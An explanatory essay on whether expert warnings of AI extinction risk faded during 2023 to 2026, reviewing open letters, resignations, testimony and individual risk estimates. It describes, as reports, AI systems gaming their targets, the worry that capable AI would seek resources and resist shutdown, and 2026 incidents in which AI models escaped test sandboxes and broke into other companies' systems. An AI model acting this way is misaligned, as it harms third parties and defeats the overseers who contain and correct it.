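# Expert warnings of AI catastrophe in 2023 and 2024, and whether attention has shifted to near-term harms

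## What a shift in attention would mean, and who says it happened

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose, in November 2022. By early February 2023 it had more than 100 million users. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the launch "caught the world off-guard" (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Within months, parliaments and newspaper front pages were discussing a worry previously held by a few academics and bloggers, that machines of this kind, once much more capable, could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found the field and share a Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), signed public warnings, as did the heads of several companies that build the systems.

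By January 2024, other observers were reporting that people were talking less about extinction and had gone back to deepfakes, jobs, copyright and practical uses of the software. Commentators have reported this shift several times since, but they give different dates and causes for it and disagree about where the attention went.

### The main events of 2023 and 2024

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT.
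- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training stronger models.
- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google and begins to speak publicly about the dangers of AI.
- 30 May 2023: hundreds of experts and executives sign a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
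- November 2023: governments hold the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- December 2023: European Union negotiators agree on the AI Act.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, leaves the company; a second summit meets in Seoul.
- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
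- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of frontier AI.
- October 2024: Hinton shares the Nobel Prize in Physics.

### What the terms mean

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. Writers differ on how large the harm must be. SB 1047 set the threshold at $500 million in damage or a mass-casualty event, according to The Nation (2024), and a single bad hurricane can cause that much damage.

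Writers don't always distinguish existential risks from catastrophic ones. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, bioethicist Nancy Jecker counts nuclear weapons, climate change and new infectious diseases as existential risks because they could "wipe out large numbers of people", which is the test for a catastrophic risk under the definitions above. So when someone reports that existential worries have faded, they could mean worries about either kind of risk.

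*Near-term harms*, such as disinformation, bias, fraud, privacy loss and job loss, come from AI systems that exist now or will soon. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm that downgraded women because it reproduced the company's past pattern of hiring mostly men.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. *Misuse* is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, for example through cyberattacks or weapons. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, and the usual argument for it is based on the problem of *alignment*, which is making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend.

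The argument starts from the fact that developers cannot write down everything they want. They give the system a measurable target as a substitute, and the system pursues that target. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a well-known case in which developers rewarded an agent for points in a racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Tokson and colleagues mention a system that was meant to sort data quickly but instead deleted all of it.

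A misstated target harms nobody in a racing game, but the worry is that it could in a far more capable system. Such a system would do better at almost any goal if it had more resources and nobody switched it off, so it could adopt acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown as subgoals without anyone asking it to. Bengio regards survival as the most dangerous subgoal. Hinton, as MIT Sloan reported, described the problem as getting machines smarter than people to keep doing what benefits people. He immediately added that people must manage this in a world with bad actors who want robot soldiers, which is a concern about misuse.

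### Why near-term and existential are not opposites

"Near-term" refers to when a harm arrives and "existential" to how severe it is, so a harm can be both near-term and enormous. Someone might use this year's AI models to help make a pathogen or to shut down a power grid. Such an attack could kill many people, though humanity would very probably survive.

Commentators classify cases like these to suit the story they are telling. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, cite executives' warnings about AI-enabled superweapons as a sign that existential fear had become respectable. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, had a similar worry and wanted a "cold war strategy" to contain what hostile governments and lone actors might do with AI. Gary Grossman, an executive at the public relations firm Edelman, presented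 Suleyman's worry in VentureBeat (2024) as part of a turn towards practical concerns such as disinformation.

Policies can also address both near-term harms and catastrophic risks. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. These tests can catch toxic output today, and they can also show how much dangerous information a model holds and how easily someone could manipulate it. Anyone measuring a shift in attention has to decide how to classify a government order for such tests.

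### Who says that attention moved

Several early reports came from Davos, the Swiss town where the World Economic Forum gathers business and political leaders each January. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in his newsletter article *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum* (2024) that in many hours of talk about regulation he had heard only one person bring up human extinction, and the conversation soon moved on. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI also heard less about superhuman machines getting out of control, according to Stanford HAI's *Davos 2024* (2024). According to GZERO Media's *Grown-up AI conversations are finally happening, says expert Azeem Azhar*, Azhar, a technology writer, was pleased that people were discussing copyright and regulation, whereas a year earlier experts had been busy with existential risk.

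That last baseline is odd, because a year before Davos 2024 was January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and before either of the public warnings. Chris Padilla of IBM said in an interview quoted by VentureBeat that the talk at the earlier meeting was "Gee whiz", and that by 2024 people were asking what the risks were. Nestor Maslej, who manages Stanford's annual AI Index, similarly recalls in *From Capability to Consequence* (2024) that the conversation of early 2023 was mostly about what the technology could do. If Padilla and Maslej are right, concern about risk rose between the two meetings. Ng compared Davos with six months earlier, the summer of 2023, when the warnings were recent. That comparison is easier to believe, though a decline from a peak of a few months is also less significant.

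The bluntest verdict was Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (May 2024), published the week Sutskever left OpenAI. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to bring catastrophe. Axios argued that the "ethicists", who worry about discrimination and deception, had lost too, even though the dangers they warned of had grown since ChatGPT. Most of them had left in protest or been sidelined. According to Axios, the winners were the "accelerationists", who think AI's benefits are so great that slowing it down would be a crime, and who controlled much of the industry's money.

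So neither the best-known statement of the shift nor Landay's report describes a move from existential risk to near-term harms. Landay complained that Davos had paid too little attention to deepfakes, disinformation, discrimination and the displacement of jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Industry Pivots From Doomsday Talk to Practical Problem-Solving* (2024), which covered a TED conference on AI in San Francisco, described a sector turning to "immediate societal needs and business applications", but most of the people it quoted sold AI products and talked about efficiency and growth. These sources agree fairly well about what people stopped discussing, but very little about what replaced it.

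In August 2024, three months after the Axios verdict, Arnold and Toner, two researchers at Georgetown University, wrote that existential concerns were "firmly in the mainstream" and were being heard in billion-dollar boardrooms and by senior federal officials. This contradicts Axios less than it seems to, because they also thought that industry lobbyists had pulled ahead of everyone who wanted regulation, and a fear can become respectable and still lose the argument over policy.

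Later reports gave later dates for the shift. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, concluded in Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year, that the panic had peaked and then fallen. In July 2025 Brookings located the change at the Paris summit that February, where policymakers moved away from existential risk after two years of summits on safety. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, the essayist Rohit Krishnan wrote in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* that he was now sensing doomers wake up. These reports may describe one long decline, or some of them may have been premature.

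The next two autumns fit the slide badly. In October 2025 several Nobel laureates signed a fresh warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) reported. In September 2026 Axios itself, the outlet that had declared the doomers beaten, carried a report by Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, after insiders at the AI company Anthropic warned that the technology could end humanity. The same month Brookings gathered its scholars around the question in Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*

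### Who welcomed it and who deplored it

Ng was delighted, because he thought extinction "overwhelmingly unlikely" and believed the fear of it had helped large companies to push for testing, reporting and licensing rules that would burden open-source software, which anyone may download and change. Weiss-Blatt also objected to regulation. She quoted Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the EU's AI Act, who feared that the Act may have set the bar too high, and she treated the veto of SB 1047 as a sign of the backlash. Her evidence is mixed, though. On her account, the warnings were received less well, but they also grew more drastic. Campaigners asked for a 20-year pause in 2024, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for six months.

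The Brookings article called the change "all to the good" because research money was scarce and general intelligence seemed remote. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at even a technician's level. Progress since then has made that claim outdated. The approval was conditional even then, because the article accepted that developers would have to solve the alignment problem before building such systems.

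Krishnan argued more broadly that societies adjust to technology at human speed, that real-world limits slow any growth, and that engineers make products safe as they build them because nobody would use them otherwise. He also cited the absence of any worldwide hack of the Pentagon as a reason for calm. But such a hack would most likely be misuse, so its absence is decent evidence about misuse so far but little evidence about whether people could control a much more capable system.

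Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute, deplored the shift in attention. He spoke to The Guardian at the Seoul summit in May 2024 for *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024). Only one of the summit's three high-level groups dealt with safety directly, and it covered everything from privacy breaches to catastrophe. Tegmark blamed industry lobbying and compared it with the tobacco industry's. He said the first articles linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1955 and regulation took until 1980. He granted that AI already does harm, but said that attending only to present harm was like ignoring climate change because a hurricane is due this year.

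Tegmark's critics make the reverse accusation. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from near-term harms and, in its sharper form, that companies are causing the distraction. Tegmark found this far-fetched, since a company trying to avoid regulation would have little reason to tell everyone that its product may kill them. He has a point about motive, but his own charge of lobbying rests, in the interview, on a prediction that came true and an analogy, and neither shows who changed the agenda in Seoul. After the warnings of September 2026, Lennard (2026) restated the hypothesis in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, with data centres and war machines as the neglected harms. Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end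 of the world had made matters worse.

### The version about medicine and finance

One version of the claim is that attention has moved to AI in medicine and finance in particular. This version has no clear author. The closest match comes from Jeremy Jurgens, a managing director of the World Economic Forum. In *AI and emerging technology at Davos 2024*, he described a conversation moving away from extremes and proposed adapting existing rules "in finance, healthcare, aviation etc." to AI. He mentioned those fields as places where regulators might find ready-made rules, rather than as the new focus of attention.

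Axios' *AI's reality road* (December 2023) is a looser precursor of the popular version. It described a "middle road" between doom and full speed, with examples including large American banks, which increased their responsible-AI staff by 43% between May and September 2023, and a Philips project to screen firefighters for lung cancer. In Stanford HAI's *HAI at Davos* (2025), the computer scientist Alex Pentland reported a move from "scary claims of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) to small systems that do one job well. He mentioned health and finance only among other examples. Someone could easily condense these three sources into the popular version, but it would claim more than any of them does.

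### Four claims in one

The reports above run together at least four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. Experts changed their beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is.
2. Experts stopped warning about it.
3. Governments changed their agenda.
4. Media and public attention moved.

Krishnan's explanation is about beliefs: people saw no disaster and calmed down. Tegmark's is about governments, and it can be right only if the experts are as frightened as before. The Axios verdict of May 2024 is mostly about who runs the companies, and it could be right even if all four claims were wrong.

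Finding out whether beliefs changed requires asking comparable experts the same question at two dates. A *probability question* asks how likely an outcome is, while a *priority question* asks what worries the respondent most or what deserves attention first. An answer about priorities can't stand in for one about likelihood, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% in both 2023 and 2025 and name disinformation as the most pressing problem both times. Individual estimates can't show whether experts' beliefs changed either, because each reflects only one person's view. People in the field call such an estimate a *p(doom)*, and Weiss-Blatt reports one of 80% from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

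Dated letters, papers, speeches and resignations, preferably from the same people over time, would show whether experts stopped warning. Continued warnings are easier to interpret than silence, because a scientist who goes quiet may have changed their mind or may just be tired of repeating the warning. In August 2024, between the Axios verdict and the veto, Bengio wrote in Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 was "direly needed". His article rules out the strongest form of the claim, that all experts had stopped warning, though one article doesn't establish a trend.

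For governments, the evidence is in summit declarations, laws, executive orders, and the tasks and budgets of public agencies. It can be hard to tell whether near-term harms have replaced catastrophe on the agenda or been added to it. The Seoul summit still listed catastrophe, alongside other topics. A failed bill is also ambiguous evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Newsom did not deny in his veto message that SB 1047 was a serious attempt to govern the most powerful future systems.

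Counts of articles and searches are evidence of media attention, and polls are evidence of public attention. The number of articles on a topic can rise while their share of coverage falls. Suppose that 100 of a newspaper's 1,000 articles on AI mention extinction in one year, and 150 of 3,000 do in the next. Coverage of extinction has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 10% to 5%, so the same figures could support a claim that attention rose or that it fell. Polls can show a shift only when compared with earlier results. Axios reported in December 2023 that Americans consistently told pollsters they cared more about AI's effects on their jobs and daily lives than about its long-term risks and rewards. If so, a later poll with the same result would show no shift among the public.

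## Open letters, resignations and speeches

Public warnings are the easiest part of the record to check because people sign and date them. If experts stopped warning of catastrophe in 2024, there should be fewer letters and speeches from about then, or signatories should start omitting the gravest risks. The record begins in March 2023 with a letter whose signatories worried about propaganda and jobs as well as losing control.

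### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

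The signatories expressed their fears by asking whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop minds that might outnumber and replace people, and to risk losing control of civilisation. The letter does not contain the word "extinction". Propaganda and job loss are near-term harms, and some of the proposed remedies also address such harms, including watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic.

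On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio signed the same day, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. The number of signatories later passed 31,000. Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that few of the early signatories came from the leading laboratories. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter.

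### Hinton leaves Google, May 2023

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He left Google at the start of May, after ten years there, saying he could not discuss AI safety freely while the company paid him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* quotes him as saying that Google had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton had changed his estimate of the technology. Hamilton (2023) sets out Hinton's reasoning in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the systems behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Hinton suspected that such systems had a better learning algorithm than the brain's. They could also share copies of what they learned almost instantly, which people can't do. He had expected machines to overtake people eventually, and he now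 thought they were very close to doing so.

MIT Sloan reported that two days after the news broke, he was calling AI a relatively imminent "existential threat". His most immediate worry, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, was that fake text, pictures and videos would soon flood the internet and that ordinary people would not be able to tell them from real ones. He also feared that people would use AI to sway elections and fight wars, and he suggested an international agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

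### One sentence, 30 May 2023

David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of replacing the long letter with a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it as the *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors from China, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief.

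The sentence is only about extinction, and the signatories asked for no particular action. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept it short to unite people who disagreed about the specific risks and the steps to take. He thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. But in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and said the world had to confront the threat to human existence as well. In a Twitter thread accompanying the launch, he described managing several risks at once as "yes/and" rather than "either/or".

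### Bengio's essays and testimony, 2023

Bengio put more of the argument in writing than any other prominent signatory. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), he defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Such harm would be existential only in the worst case. He started from the premise that brains are biological machines, so engineers could in principle build something equally intelligent. Because computers have advantages over brains in speed, memory and communication, he argued, a machine that matched people would soon surpass them. If it also pursued its own goals, and those goals left out human wellbeing, it could become dangerous without anyone having wanted that.

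Yoshua Bengio's June *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* began with harms that AI was already causing, such as the amplification of discrimination, and with the concentration of power in a few hands. On 25 July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he reported that many leading researchers had brought forward their estimates of when machines would reach broad human-level ability. He asked for regulation and public investment in research. In a revised version, he distinguished misuse by bad actors from loss of control, and noted that someone might cause loss of control deliberately by setting a powerful system free.

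The other witnesses were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) highlights their remarks on global security but notes that senators and witnesses also discussed privacy, misinformation and jobs. Bengio returned to the Senate on 6 December for a forum with "doomsday scenarios" in its title. To show how fast AI was changing, he recalled in the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

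### Chinese and Western scientists, 2023 and 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together. Bengio, Russell and two scientists at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao (another Turing laureate) and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The participants asked governments to require registration of the most capable models, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

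In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing proposed red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. Hinton also signed. In Venice that September, participants warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and asked states to prepare for AI emergencies together. These statements barely mention bias or job loss, so they are narrower than the pause letter. Several of the same scientists had published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in Science in May.

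Axios declared that doomers had lost between the Beijing and Venice statements. It had still been relaying their warnings in February, when *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported that Hinton "warns anyone who'll listen" that people are building something that could control and obliterate them.

### The right to warn, June 2024

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

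The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in extinction. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried these employees was legal.

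One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. He told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. The letter contains no such figure, and someone with a far lower estimate could have signed it.

### Hinton's Nobel Prize, late 2024

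When the Nobel committee telephoned Hinton in October 2024, he mentioned the threat of AI systems "getting out of control". In his banquet speech in December, he began with near-term harms. He spoke of echo chambers, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, criminals using AI for phishing, new viruses, and weapons that choose whom to kill, and said that all of these needed urgent attention from governments. He then turned to digital beings more intelligent than people, and said that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of them.

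Later that month he told BBC radio that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, up from his earlier figure of 10%. The best-known person giving the warning therefore ended the year with a larger audience and a slightly higher estimate, even though the panic had supposedly faded.

### LeCun and others who disagreed

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta in 2023, did not sign the May statement. An early list of the pause letter's signatories wrongly included his name, and he replied that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise.

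LeCun argued at the time that nobody yet had a basic design for a machine as intelligent as a dog, so it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman machines safe. He expected engineers to make such systems safe as they built them, as they had done with jet engines. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. His argument is serious, and it allows for machines that reach human-level intelligence. Bengio's testimony lists LeCun among the researchers who had revised their timelines, so the two disagreed less about whether such machines would come than about whether engineers could correct their mistakes along the way. Bengio fears that an AI system, unlike a faulty jet engine, could have a reason to resist repair.

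LeCun's view hasn't changed. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable" and isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He says the agents did what their developers had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

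Some security specialists read the incidents in a similar way, but with less confidence about the long run. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that these had generally been security incidents and that better security practice was the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future. Anthropic, whose models had got into real systems during tests, first attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failures. After finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, which had led them to use the access that faulty test set-ups left open. This counts at least partly against LeCun's account, because a better sandbox would have stopped the models without changing what they were inclined to do.

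Other critics in 2023 came from outside the field. The retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer called the claim of extinction risk "BS" and the statement a "look at me" by software people, as Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) reported. She thought global warming and nuclear weapons were the real risks.

### The charge of marketing

Because company heads were warning that their own product might kill everyone while racing to build it, many people concluded that the warnings were advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy. The strategy relies on the idea that a technology that could end the world must be powerful enough to improve a business. HeraldNet's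 opinion piece *Comment* offers a precedent from more than a decade ago, when the founders of DeepMind talked openly about existential danger while raising money from the investor Peter Thiel and others.

A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz compared the campaign to Facebook's habit of asking for regulation and then taking part when legislators wrote it. Altman had said that he would support licences for the makers of the largest models, and small competitors would find a licence harder to obtain. The journalist Natasha Lomas, quoted in Salon, noted that the May statement didn't call for a pause, which might have hurt OpenAI. This is the best evidence for the charge, because the chief executives signed the statement, which required nothing of them, but not the letter that demanded a pause.

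The usual reply is that many signatories had no commercial interest in AI. The Center for AI Safety could point to Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and to experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Hinton had given up his job. A writer in Undark answered that scientists benefit too, since a field that could end the world looks important and attracts funding. That is plausible for a computer science laboratory but not for a climate scientist, though a climate scientist's signature is weaker evidence about AI. The signatories with the least to gain often had the least expertise, and Hinton and Bengio carry so much weight in this dispute because they are exceptions. Some of the academics also later took jobs in industry. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed in 2023 as professors at Berkeley, and by 2026 they were vice-presidents at Google and Meta.

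The companies' later actions don't fit either story neatly. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a state bill that would have set binding rules on catastrophic risk. This is evidence against the idea that any regulation would have served OpenAI's purpose, but it doesn't refute the charge of capture, because a company can want rules it helps to write and still oppose others. Critics also disagree about whether frightening people is good marketing. LeCun thinks the executives' warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

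If the executives were insincere, their signatures would deserve less weight, but that would not affect whether Hinton's reasoning about learning algorithms is right. Most of the warnings above do not depend on those signatures.

### What a signature can show

An open letter doesn't show how many researchers share its view, because signatories choose themselves. If, for example, 20,000 people worldwide do serious research on AI, the 350 or so signatories of May 2023 would be under 2% of them, even if all were researchers. Nobody knows how many of the rest would have signed, refused or been indifferent. Only a survey with a known group of respondents can show whether the signatories spoke for a small minority or for nearly everyone.

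A growing number of signatures means little for the same reason. The institute's later statement on superintelligence has more than 134,000 signatories, but most are members of the public, so the total reflects how widely the statement spread. The Center for AI Safety at least confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, and the mistake over LeCun suggests this was worth doing.

People who disagree can also sign the same short text. The May sentence is about how much priority the risk deserves, so people can agree with it while holding very different probabilities in mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could sign, and so could someone who puts it at 1%, because even a 1% chance of losing everyone is worth a great deal of effort to avoid. Signatories could also want different responses, from a research grant to a ban. With the pause letter, by contrast, people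 who agreed about the danger could refuse to sign because they thought a six-month pause was pointless or impossible to enforce. Hinton did not sign it, but within weeks of its release he was warning of an existential threat.

Still, a signature shows that a named person was willing to be publicly associated with a claim on a given date. Signatures from people who signed again later are the most useful for judging whether attention has shifted.

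### Whether the warnings stopped

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Hinton, Bengio and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also signed the May 2023 statement, were among them. The signatories warned of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children and mass unemployment, and said that meaningful human control would become increasingly hard to exert.

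The superintelligence statement followed in October. The signatories went much further than a six-month pause, asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had all signed in 2023, did not. Their absence is evidence that they disagreed about the remedy, but it doesn't show that they had changed their minds about the risk.

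By February 2026, staff at AI companies were issuing warnings more often. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere going public, some of them by resigning. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed on 28 July, with 1,134 signatories at its release according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories, who all worked for leading AI companies, wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing development across the whole industry because, they said, each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

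This letter was milder than the pause letter because it did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Its signatories were much closer to AI development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The letter does not mention extinction, though one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that the world was in a "deadly race". Altman said in an interview the same day that society might need time "to harden around these new capability levels" (ABC7, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

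### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months there. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

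Coxon's complaint, as summarised in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), was that the companies' safety work was inadequate under pressure. He didn't claim it was fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions but proposed little else, and Forlini (2026) objected that he had not said what the public should do.

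Resignations of this kind were familiar by then, but this one differed because of the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on the science of alignment and was staying in his job. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). This is one employee's claim about the whole group. It fits the list of signatories from July, but nobody has published a poll of AI company staff by rank to test it.

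A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Others again called it marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon had already told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI. A serving alignment lead's public statement that his employer has no plan seems unlikely to attract investors, though both companies will have to disclose serious risks in their prospectuses anyway.

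### Individual estimates and changes of mind

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described how millions of people were discovering that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the risk of human extinction. Most of those estimates were old, and they measure different things.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | about 20% | AI turns out catastrophic |
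| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction within thirty years |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years would mean about 1% a year, while Hinton's 10% to 20% over thirty years would mean between 0.35% and 0.75%. That assumption is unrealistic, but it shows why the percentages can't be compared without their time periods. Amodei's figure covers bad outcomes that may fall well short of extinction. Hinton has also said that his own estimate is above 50% before he allows for the views of less worried colleagues. Either of his figures can fairly be quoted, but the lower one makes him sound calmer.

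Outright reversals are hard to find among the prominent signatories of 2023. Amodei, Zaremba, Dragan, Song and John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, all signed in May 2023 and again in July 2026. Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter, wrote in 2026 that AI was not going to kill all humans, but this was not a clear reversal. The letter did not commit him to believing that AI would cause human extinction, and he had long criticized exaggerated claims for AI.

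The clearest changes were in the remedies these figures proposed and in how hopeful they were. Altman supported licensing in 2023. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies could release models would be disastrous for America's lead, and by July 2026 he was saying that developers might have to slow down. Bengio said in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic because he believed he had found a technical route to safe systems, which was to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Hinton suggested in 2025 that developers might give machines something like a mother's concern for her child. Neither Bengio nor Hinton withdrew his warning, and both signed the call for a prohibition in October 2025.

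Meta's position changed more visibly than any individual's, but more because its staff changed than because anyone there changed their mind. None of its leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023, whereas its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Zhao had come from OpenAI, and LeCun had left to start his own company.

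## Scientific papers and reports on loss of control

The open letters stated a fear in a few lines, mostly without giving reasons. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave those reasons in order. They released the paper in October 2023, and Science published it on 20 May 2024, the same month Axios declared the doomers beaten. The 25 co-authors include three Turing laureates (Bengio, Hinton and Yao), the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They called it a consensus paper, but the consensus was only among themselves, and they conceded in the abstract that researchers did not agree on how exactly the extreme risks arise.

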